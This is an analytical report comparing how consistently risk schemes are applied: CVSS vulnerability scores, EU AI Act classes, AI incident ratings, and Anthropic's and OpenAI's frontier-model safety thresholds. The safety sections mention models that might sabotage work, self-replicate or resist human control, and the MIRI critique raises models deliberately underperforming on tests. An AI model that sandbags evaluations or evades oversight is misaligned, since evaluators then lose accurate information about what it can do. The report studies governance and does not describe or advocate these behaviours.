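Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested whether people who rate flaws professionally give the same answers. They recruited 196 CVSS users, with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it, and asked each to rate four flaws from short descriptions. The study focused on three metrics that experienced raters had said caused arguments, so its results show the weak points of CVSS rather than its average performance. But the flaws were ordinary, and included the top three types on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

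| Metric | Flaw | Users' answers | Answer based on the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF in Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | Network |
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF in Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | Local |
| Attack vector | Intercepted banking-app traffic | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | Network |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required | Required |
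| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required | Required |
| Scope | Five different flaws | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed for each | Changed for two, unchanged for three |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click on a prepared link. In the stored kind, the code sits on the website and runs for everyone who opens the page. The manual counts opening the page as user interaction, but 42% of users answered that no interaction was necessary. Two users picked at random would agree about this 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses.

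Such an answer can change the label. The reflected flaw has an official score of 6.1, which is "medium". If a rater decides that no user has to take part, the formula gives 7.2, which is "high".

Results were worst for the scope metric. Users split about 60 to 40 on all five flaws, whether the correct answer was "changed" or "unchanged", so their answers contained almost no information about the flaw. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

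Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. For scope, it was below 0.1 on every flaw. For attack vector, it was 0.33 on the Chrome flaw but 0.75 on the intercepted banking traffic, although users were about equally divided on both. The values differ because the coefficient, like weighted kappa, treats near misses as smaller disagreements, and "adjacent" is one step from "network" while "local" is two.

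The manual covers most of these cases, but the guidance is spread over three documents, and about 30% of the users had never read them. Those who used the documents while rating gave more correct answers, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in correct answers. Wunder and colleagues therefore blame the metrics and the documentation more than the users.

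Some users also decided on the score first and chose inputs to produce it. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" arbitrarily to lower the score to "low" for a weakness that does no damage by itself. Techel and colleagues could only speculate that avalanche forecasters do the same.

### The same people nine months later

In a follow-up, 59 of the users each rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two new ones. Their severity ratings changed as follows:

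| Flaw | People | Same | Lower | Higher | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Missing protection for a login cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, and 68% of the users changed at least one. The flaws themselves had not changed, and the ratings moved down 24 times and up 27 times, so people hadn't simply become stricter. Much of the disagreement between users must therefore be noise. Clearer wording could still reduce that noise, because someone who finds a question ambiguous may answer it differently each time.

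The participants worked alone from a paragraph of text. At work, raters usually know more about the product, and 55% said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores. The extra knowledge and the reviews probably make real ratings more consistent. Most participants knew that scores depend on who calculates them, but most still found CVSS useful.

### Disagreement in published scores

The severity scores published for real software flaws often differ. Software makers, research groups and other organisations publish scores, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often publishes its own for the same flaws. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the two in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*. For 194 of 266 organisations (73%), the typical flaw had at least one metric that the organisation and the NVD scored differently. That share fell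 to 48% when flaws the NVD hadn't scored were counted as agreements. Of the roughly 44,000 flaws that both had rated, about 61% had different scores.

Some of these differences are legitimate. A software distributor may switch on a protection that the original developers leave off, which makes the same flaw less severe in its product. Raters also have different information. When a company withholds details, NVD analysts assume the worst, and they give a flaw announced without any details a 10.0.

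Neither explanation works as well when one organisation appears to contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues found 291 groups of Microsoft flaws with identical descriptions, and Microsoft had rated flaws differently within 207 of them. When the researchers also required the same type of weakness and product, ratings still differed in 75 of 159 groups. Flaws described with the same stock sentence may differ in ways the sentence leaves out, so this isn't a true retest. But a customer who has only the description can't see why one flaw is "critical" and another "medium".

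The two sides disagreed much more often when the outside organisation published first than when the NVD did, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from organisations following a score they have already seen. However, Zhang and colleagues report that consistency has improved since 2025.

Agreement on CVSS scores also wouldn't make them a measure of risk. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, says that a score describes how severe a flaw is and shouldn't serve as a risk rating, yet 56% of Wunder's participants used CVSS in risk assessments. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and reports a kappa of 0.00. The two systems can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. But a company that repairs flaws in order of CVSS score may spend its time on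 severe flaws that nobody attacks.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) revised two of the three metrics on which Wunder's users had disagreed. It replaced scope with separate ratings of the damage to the flawed system and to other systems. User interaction now has three possible answers, "none", "passive" and "active". Most stored cross-site scripting counts as passive, and reflected cross-site scripting counts as active. The third metric, attack vector, keeps its four possible answers. Version 4.0 also adds a metric for the conditions an attack requires, and the total number of metrics rises from eight to eleven.

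FIRST also replaced the formula. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 sets and asked experts to compare examples from them. It used these comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe, and experts then chose where each label should begin. The score is now openly based on expert judgement about order, but it still has a decimal. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives only the label in its own version.

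Nobody seems to have repeated Wunder's experiment with version 4.0. The closest test is in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents. Eight people answered the eleven questions, plus ten more about AI agents, for 25 threats, and the researchers calculated severity bands from the answers. Two raters' answers gave the same band 92% of the time, and the raters matched an earlier reference rating in 111 of 120 cases.

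That 92% agreement is far better than any result in Wunder's study, and the raters didn't calculate the band themselves, which made it harder for them to work backwards from a preferred result. But the figure isn't corrected for chance, and two raters can disagree on several answers and still end up in the same band. The specialists who maintain CVSS needed several meetings after the release of version 4.0 to clarify what counts as user interaction.

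### "High-risk" under the AI Act

The AI Act has four classes. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Chatbots and some other systems have transparency duties, and the remaining systems have no mandatory requirements. A high-risk system can also have transparency duties, so the classes aren't a strict ordinal scale with one level for each case.

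A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under one of 20 other EU laws. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants by profiling them wouldn't, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

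Companies don't have to estimate likelihood and severity from scratch because, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, the lawmakers assessed risk in general terms when they set the classes and criteria. But many of the criteria are abstract, so companies still have to judge how they apply to a particular system. The exception, for example, requires somebody to decide whether a risk is "significant".

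### Can people apply the classes?

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in companies. Its report *AI Act* (2023) lists 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. Those cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

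Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the final text and the analysis left out the exception in Article 6(3). The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* also notes that missing information about some systems contributed to the unclear results, so the wording of the law wasn't the only cause.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* later classified the highest-risk product of each of 628 German AI startups under the final Act, using lawyers, a language model and manual checks. It classed 142 startups as high-risk and could not conclusively classify 69 (11%), so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 23% to 34%. That range is much narrower than in 2023. The final text may be clearer, but the sample and method also changed. Both studies gave a single verdict for each system, so neither shows whether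 another team would have reached the same one.

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied the people who will have to classify AI systems. At a company with more than 100,000 employees, 78 practitioners used an online questionnaire to classify their own. In the main trial, 21 of 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other EU laws and independent assessment, which requires detailed knowledge of up to 20 laws.

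The researchers had watched the first 11 participants at work. Several struggled to decide whether their product was an "AI system". The term "safety component" was especially likely to mislead because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing, and so wouldn't report any difficulty. When asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use.

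Each participant classified a different system, so the study has no agreement figure. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests language models on generated scenarios and treats the prohibited and high-risk classes as fairly well defined. It finds the line between limited and minimal risk much harder to draw, because a few keywords could move a scenario from one class to the other. It also uses "limited risk" for systems that are in or near critical fields but don't pose a significant risk, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues use the term for systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

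The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline for official guidance. It interprets the main terms and gives practical examples, the kind of help that Schnitzer's participants used most. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines won't be binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

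### Rating AI incidents after the fact

Harm that has already happened can also be hard to rate. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises two of them for having no detailed classification of severity. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable.

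*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, contains the most relevant agreement test. In a random sample of 150 incidents, agreement between raters was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and whether to flag the incident as a worst case. The worst-case flag is the closest of the three to a severity rating. The raters later settled their differences by discussion, so the final data look more certain than the original judgements were.

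Other tests measure agreement on the subject of an incident rather than its severity. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI security incidents. On average, the tags they had in common made up 71% of all the tags they used, but the overlap with ChatGPT's tags was about 55%.

Newer language models can code far more incidents than people can. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used two Claude models to code 1,901 incidents from the same written instructions. Both models come from Anthropic and may share biases, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters.

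### Many small questions or one legal judgement

As with the avalanche matrix, the separate questions in CVSS show where raters disagree. Wunder and colleagues could identify scope as the metric raters disagreed on most, and version 4.0 no longer has it. Two lawyers who disagree about whether a hiring tool poses a "significant" risk have no separate ratings to compare.

Classifying a system under the AI Act involves answering a series of questions, about a dozen in Schnitzer's tool, but one answer can decide the class. A company that wrongly concludes its software isn't a safety component may avoid all the high-risk requirements. A wrong answer in CVSS often has less effect. About 40% of Wunder's participants chose the wrong attack vector for the Acrobat flaw, but that mistake alone would have left the label at "high".

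A fixed formula can't adapt to cases its designers didn't foresee. Critics of CVSS version 3 objected that it ignored danger to human life, which matters when the flaw is in a medical device. A regulator applying the AI Act can consider the whole situation. Courts can also settle the meaning of a disputed term for everyone, whereas CVSS users can keep ignoring the manual.

Nobody seems to have tested how consistently people apply the AI Act, so the absence of a finding like Wunder's coin tosses is not evidence that they apply it more consistently. In one cheap test, twenty compliance officers could classify the same thirty systems, read the Commission's guidelines, and then classify thirty more.

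Under both schemes, the organisation responsible for a product often rates it. When a software maker scores a flaw in its own product too low, the NVD may publish a higher score beside it. A company that decides its hiring tool falls under the Article 6(3) exception must document its reasons, but usually no one else checks them unless the authorities ask to see them.

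## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and the thresholds that replaced them

The AI developer Anthropic also rates its own products. In September 2023 it published a voluntary safety plan called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The more dangerous a model's abilities, the higher its level and the stricter the safeguards. Kasirzadeh summarises the levels, here in shortened form:

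| Level | Models |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Narrow systems with no clear catastrophic risk, such as chess programs |
| ASL-2 | The general-purpose models of the time, which might show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving unreliable information about bioweapons |
| ASL-3 | Models that pose a substantial risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that have a limited ability to copy themselves and survive on their own |
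| ASL-4 | Models with much higher risks, better than the best humans in some worrying areas |
| ASL-N | Anything beyond that, perhaps including systems that could survive for a long time against human resistance |

Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

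### A set of precautions

Anthropic modelled the ASLs loosely on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use. A biosafety level is a set of precautions, not a rating of the microbe. It covers how people work, what protective equipment they wear and how the building contains a leak. The choice of level depends on the type of work as well as the microbe's danger. A virus may need stricter precautions when technicians grow it in large quantities than when they test a blood sample for it.

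In 2023 the analogy with biosafety levels only partly held, because Anthropic used "ASL-3" both for a model with certain abilities and for the safeguards that such a model needed. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy gave the two separate names. A capability threshold now described what a model could do, and an ASL Standard became a set of technical and operational safeguards, a definition that Anthropic kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Since version 2.0, "ASL-3" has worked much more like a biosafety level, because it refers to how Anthropic protects a model rather than to what the model can do.

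The analogy is weaker for choosing the level. A laboratory can usually look up the recommended precautions for a known pathogen, but every new AI model is more like an unidentified sample. Kasirzadeh adds that biosafety levels stop at four, while Anthropic left the top of its scale open and the higher levels largely undefined. She worries that this could create a false sense of safety by suggesting that safeguards can always keep up with the models.

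Separating abilities from safeguards also let Anthropic change one without the other. In 2023 a limited ability to replicate was enough for ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at that level, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing and preparation. The same model, with that ability and no other dangerous ones, would have been at ASL-3 under the first version and could have stayed at ASL-2 under the second.

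In March 2025 Anthropic added a second weapons threshold and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, on the grounds that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. A model might be close to a human researcher at programming but far from one at biology, so a single number can't describe its ability in both.

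### The rewrite of February 2026

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic replaced its AI Safety Levels with four thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the precautions it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer promises to meet the stricter set if its competitors don't. It would still delay a highly capable model in some situations, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

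Anthropic now uses the term "ASL" only to name safeguards it already has in place. For future models, the company found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. At the first weapons threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The word "significantly" appears in both the threshold and the test of whether the safeguards are good enough.

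Anthropic has revised version 3.0 several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has these definitions of the weapons thresholds, for which Anthropic uses the short labels CB-1 and CB-2:

| | CB-1: known kinds of weapon | CB-2: new kinds of weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
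| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of one of perhaps a few hundred specialists |
| Possible harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

### "Significantly help"

Evaluators who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a model's help is significant, because the word has several senses. Suppose one novice in 10,000 could make a certain weapon with a search engine, and three in 10,000 could make it with an AI model. The model triples the success rate, which sounds significant. But it adds only two successes per 10,000 attempts, which might sound negligible to someone who thinks few people will ever try. And a trial with 100 novices in each group would probably find no successes at all, so a statistician would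 report no significant difference.

Anthropic hasn't always used the same words, either. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about version 2.0, uses "meaningfully assist". A press report on a 2025 model, copied on Longterm Wiki, quotes "substantially increase". Anthropic presumably means the same thing each time, but an evaluator could reasonably set a different threshold for each phrase.

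Uplift also depends on what the new model is compared with. For CB-2, Anthropic compares it with a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023. It sets no such baseline for CB-1. If evaluators compare each model with last year's, every new model may add only a little help while the total keeps growing.

### "Basic technical backgrounds"

Two companies could test the same model on people who fairly count as having basic technical backgrounds and get different results. An undergraduate STEM degree could be in biology or mathematics, and graduates in those subjects would need very different kinds of help with a biological weapon. The biologists might succeed at the laboratory work, while the mathematicians might all fail even with good instructions.

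The definition of harm has also become less precise. Version 3.4 no longer includes the 2023 policy's figures for deaths and damage. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves numerical definitions to the laws that contain them. Kasirzadeh feared that developers might manipulate the figures. Without them, a developer can still interpret the term to suit itself.

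### The evidence on biology

Written tests of biological knowledge are no longer much use for judging a model's risk. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, because a novice who gets correct answers from a model may still fail at the laboratory work.

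A better test is to have novices do real laboratory work with and without AI. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind but still found the results ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, developers have also released stronger models. Even if it gave good evidence that an older model provided little uplift, it would be weak evidence about the current model, which is the one that needs a rating.

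According to the press report, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on producing biological weapons. This ranks the models but doesn't locate the threshold, because Opus 4 could be better than its predecessors and still be well below the point at which its help becomes significant.

### "Fully automate"

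Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more than any other. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces the first version, from 2024. A model crossed that threshold if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it brought about a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. In 2025 Anthropic split these conditions into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

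"Fully" is the hardest word to apply in the first alternative. A model that does 95% of a junior researcher's tasks hasn't fully automated the job, but the remaining 5% may be trivial or may be the part that matters. A junior researcher also has a manager who checks the work, so it's unclear whether a model that needs the same checking should pass. The threshold also depends on whom Anthropic hires, since a less capable model would meet it at a company with weaker recruits.

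Anthropic's evidence has come partly from surveys of its own staff, who know the work best and use the models every day. But the question of whether a model can replace a junior researcher is ambiguous. Employees who all answer no may be picturing different jobs, just as Sherman Kent's colleagues approved one phrase with different odds in mind. The employees' answers may also be biased because the result affects their employer.

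In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. That was a sensible way to handle the doubt, but anyone who read only the determination would have missed how uncertain it was.

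Version 3.0 had no threshold for replacing a junior researcher. Its working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. The difference is large, since doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

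Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a hypothetical example. In a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, so training is effectively 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means reaching 81 in one year. Doubling the 9 instead would put the threshold at 18, which is far too low.

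Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues. The normal rate is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

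This is much more precise than "dramatic acceleration", but evaluators still have to choose a measure of progress and estimate what would have happened without AI. That estimate will become harder to make as more time passes since the years before AI did much of the research. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

### Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" rule

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy required the higher standard for models that had reached a threshold, and also "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". Anthropic had decided that ASL-3 wasn't necessary for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it couldn't reach the same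 conclusion for Opus 4.

To illustrate this rule, suppose that experts could score a model's ability to help with weapons from 0 to 100, that the threshold is 60, and that testing narrows each model's score to a range.

| Model | Plausible range | Has it crossed 60? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 40 | No | ASL-2 |
| B | 40 to 70 | Unclear | ASL-3 |
| C | 70 to 90 | Yes | ASL-3 |

Models B and C get the same safeguards, although B may be no more dangerous than A. If better tests narrowed B's range to between 40 and 45, Anthropic could move it down to ASL-2 without any change to the model. Anthropic said it might remove Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. A model's level, like an asteroid's on the Torino scale, can change because people know more about it.

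The rule makes sense as a precaution, because needless safeguards do far less harm than a biological attack would. It also gives developers a reason to test carefully, since poor tests lead to stricter safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that Anthropic had started preparing ASL-3 early because it expected future models to need it. OpenAI has applied a similar rule to its own levels.

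But the rule makes the level a poor measure of danger. "ASL-3" covers both models that evaluators know to be dangerous and models that they don't understand well enough to rule out danger. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The confusion is understandable because both kinds of model had the same safeguards.

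Two evaluators with the same estimate for model B could also easily disagree about how far below the threshold counts as "sufficiently far". Anthropic set a numerical buffer for this margin in 2023 but dropped the number in 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support one.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes that staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 safeguards had to achieve. Some thought that ASL-3 security had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it didn't. An amendment in the same month as the Opus 4 release explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the requirement. The levels named the precautions instead of the danger, which moved some of the ambiguity into the precautions.

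### Mythos 5 and the meaning of "substitute"

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of weapon.

The two statements are compatible under the wording that had taken effect two weeks earlier, on 26 May, because a model crosses CB-2 only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist. If a model saves a team of PhDs months of work but the team still needs that specialist, the model gives significant uplift and stays below the threshold.

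The judgement would have been much harder to defend under the February wording. CB-2 then described a model that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, which is very close to what Anthropic reported about Mythos 5. Significant help alone wouldn't have been enough, though, because the weapons also had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May revision made the first requirement harder to meet but lowered the second to damage comparable to COVID-19.

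Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the threat more closely. That is plausible, because almost any capable model helps experts to some extent, and it is easier to picture a model replacing a specialist than one helping "significantly". But Anthropic made the change shortly before announcing that its new model was below the threshold, which is likely to raise some suspicion. It would have been useful for a second team to rate Mythos 5 under both wordings.

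The burden of proof seems to have changed too. In 2025, Anthropic treated a model as over the threshold if evaluators couldn't tell whether it was. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and the research threshold applies only "if we determine" that a model meets one of the two conditions. An uncertain case that would have counted as over the threshold in 2025 could therefore count as below it in 2026, which makes a finding that a threshold has not been crossed less reassuring than it used to be.

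However, deciding that a model has reached the threshold now has smaller consequences than before. At CB-2, Anthropic's own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share its findings with policymakers. Under the old policy, the corresponding threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop until it could keep out state-backed hackers.

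### Opus 5.5

In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and found no sustained twofold acceleration of research.

The band between the two weapons thresholds is very wide. A model at the bottom can just help a science graduate with a known weapon, while one near the top can do almost everything a world-leading specialist could do for a well-funded team. Most governments would want to know which they were dealing with. Avalanche level 3 and the middle cells of a risk matrix have the same problem, though Swiss forecasters can refine the avalanche level with a plus or minus.

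The finding of "no twofold acceleration" in research also doesn't mean that AI contributed little. In July Anthropic had considered what to do if AI progress stayed constant but would have been far slower without AI tools. For example, the remaining problems might become so hard that human researchers alone would manage only half the old pace, while AI kept progress at the full pace. AI would then have doubled the speed of research compared with what people could do alone. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because progress might well continue at the same rate without speeding up. That decision is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration.

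### The measurement critique

Kasirzadeh treats the 2023 policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, so Anthropic infers it from test results and other signs and reports it as a level. She asks whether different evaluators would give a model the same level (reliability) and whether the level reflects the actual risk (validity).

Her paper is an argument and contains no measurements of reliability. Anthropic could test reliability directly by giving two separate teams the same model and evidence and asking each for a verdict, much as Lazar and colleagues did with 68 avalanche forecasters. Anthropic has published several determinations, but each is a single verdict from one company, so there is no measure of how often separate assessors agree.

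On validity, she argues that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, can find only the problems that testers think to look for. People may use the released model in ways that no tester tried. Under the policy, Anthropic also rated models one at a time, but two models that each fall below a threshold might still be dangerous when used together. Since February 2026 Anthropic has published regular Risk Reports that cover all its public models, but it continues to assess each model or group of similar models separately, so this objection still applies.

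She is most concerned about false negatives, models that a developer rates too low. She suggests tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its ratings and having outside panels refine the criteria. The first idea would require a way to detect wrong ratings before a catastrophe reveals them.

### MIRI's critique

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, assesses five companies' policies more harshly, including Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, published the paper, but the views are the writers' own and not those of MIRI as a whole. The three approve of the separation of safeguards from abilities, and of Anthropic's practice of arguing that a model is far enough from a threshold.

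Their main objection is that a test shows only the minimum a model can do. A model that designs a weapon in a test has that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt or further training, or might be underperforming on purpose. Developers tend to treat a low score as proof of low ability. Collman and colleagues add the missing qualifiers to the companies' own sentences, inserting "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its safeguards are appropriate for its models to show that the claim rests on the company's belief.

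The "cannot rule out" rule partly answers this objection, because under it a developer can't rely on an absence of evidence. But the developer still has to show that some models are below the threshold, and most of the evidence it can offer is that they did badly on tests. The objection is therefore strongest where Anthropic says a model hasn't crossed a threshold, as it did for Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold.

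Collman and colleagues also argue that companies should publish their best estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even if it is only a guess, as NASA does for mission failure. None of the five policies requires this, and the researchers suspect that companies avoid it because an honest figure would look unacceptable. Anthropic now describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but its policy requires only an overall assessment, not a probability.

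A published numerical guess might look more exact than it was, but it would still be informative. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and Anthropic's readers currently cannot tell which.

### Why Anthropic prefers arguments to levels

Anthropic concedes much of this. When it announced version 3.0, it said its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some of them, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it can't make a strong case for that when it doesn't know whether its own model is dangerous.

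Karnofsky thinks the original mistake was to imagine that a model would cross a single line, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the danger to be obvious. He wrote that, nine months after Opus 4, Anthropic still could not show whether the risk was low or high. He expects this "grey zone" to last a long time.

Karnofsky also says that under the old levels he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities in question. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause while its competitors carried on. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Some users of the computer security scores, with far less at stake, chose their answers to get the result they wanted.

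Removing the consequences should make honest ratings easier, but it also removes some of the reason for having thresholds, as Karnofsky partly acknowledges. He says the old policy led Anthropic to build defences against weapons misuse that it wouldn't otherwise have built. He hopes public goals and the embarrassment of missing them will have a similar effect, but says this remains an open question.

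Under Anthropic's present approach, a developer argues its case instead of passing set tests, which makes consistency harder to achieve. The company warns in version 3.4 that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that outside bodies, ideally with government backing, decide whose arguments are adequate.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. A trust that helps oversee the company can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly rates a model below that threshold, this requirement doesn't apply.

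## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels in use

Anthropic has dropped its numbered levels, but OpenAI still rates its models with two signal words, "High" and "Critical". AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the first version of the company's safety plan to 18 December 2023. That version had four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical), and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

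The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI said it removed the lower levels because they played no practical part in its work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the remaining two as "clear thresholds", each tied to specific commitments.

The meaning of the levels also changed in 2025. OpenAI had previously rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A level now describes what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses a request, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. A model can therefore be rated Critical even if OpenAI considers it safe to release.

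The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the removal of the lower levels. It concedes that they may have had no practical effect, but argues that they helped readers place a model on a scale from 0.0 (no danger) to 4.0 (Critical). The complaint is reasonable, although an ordinal scale doesn't justify the decimals. When OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini, the first models under the new version, it reported only that neither reached High in any category. That rating alone doesn't show how close they came.

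### Which dangers get a level

OpenAI assigns levels only to dangers that meet all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
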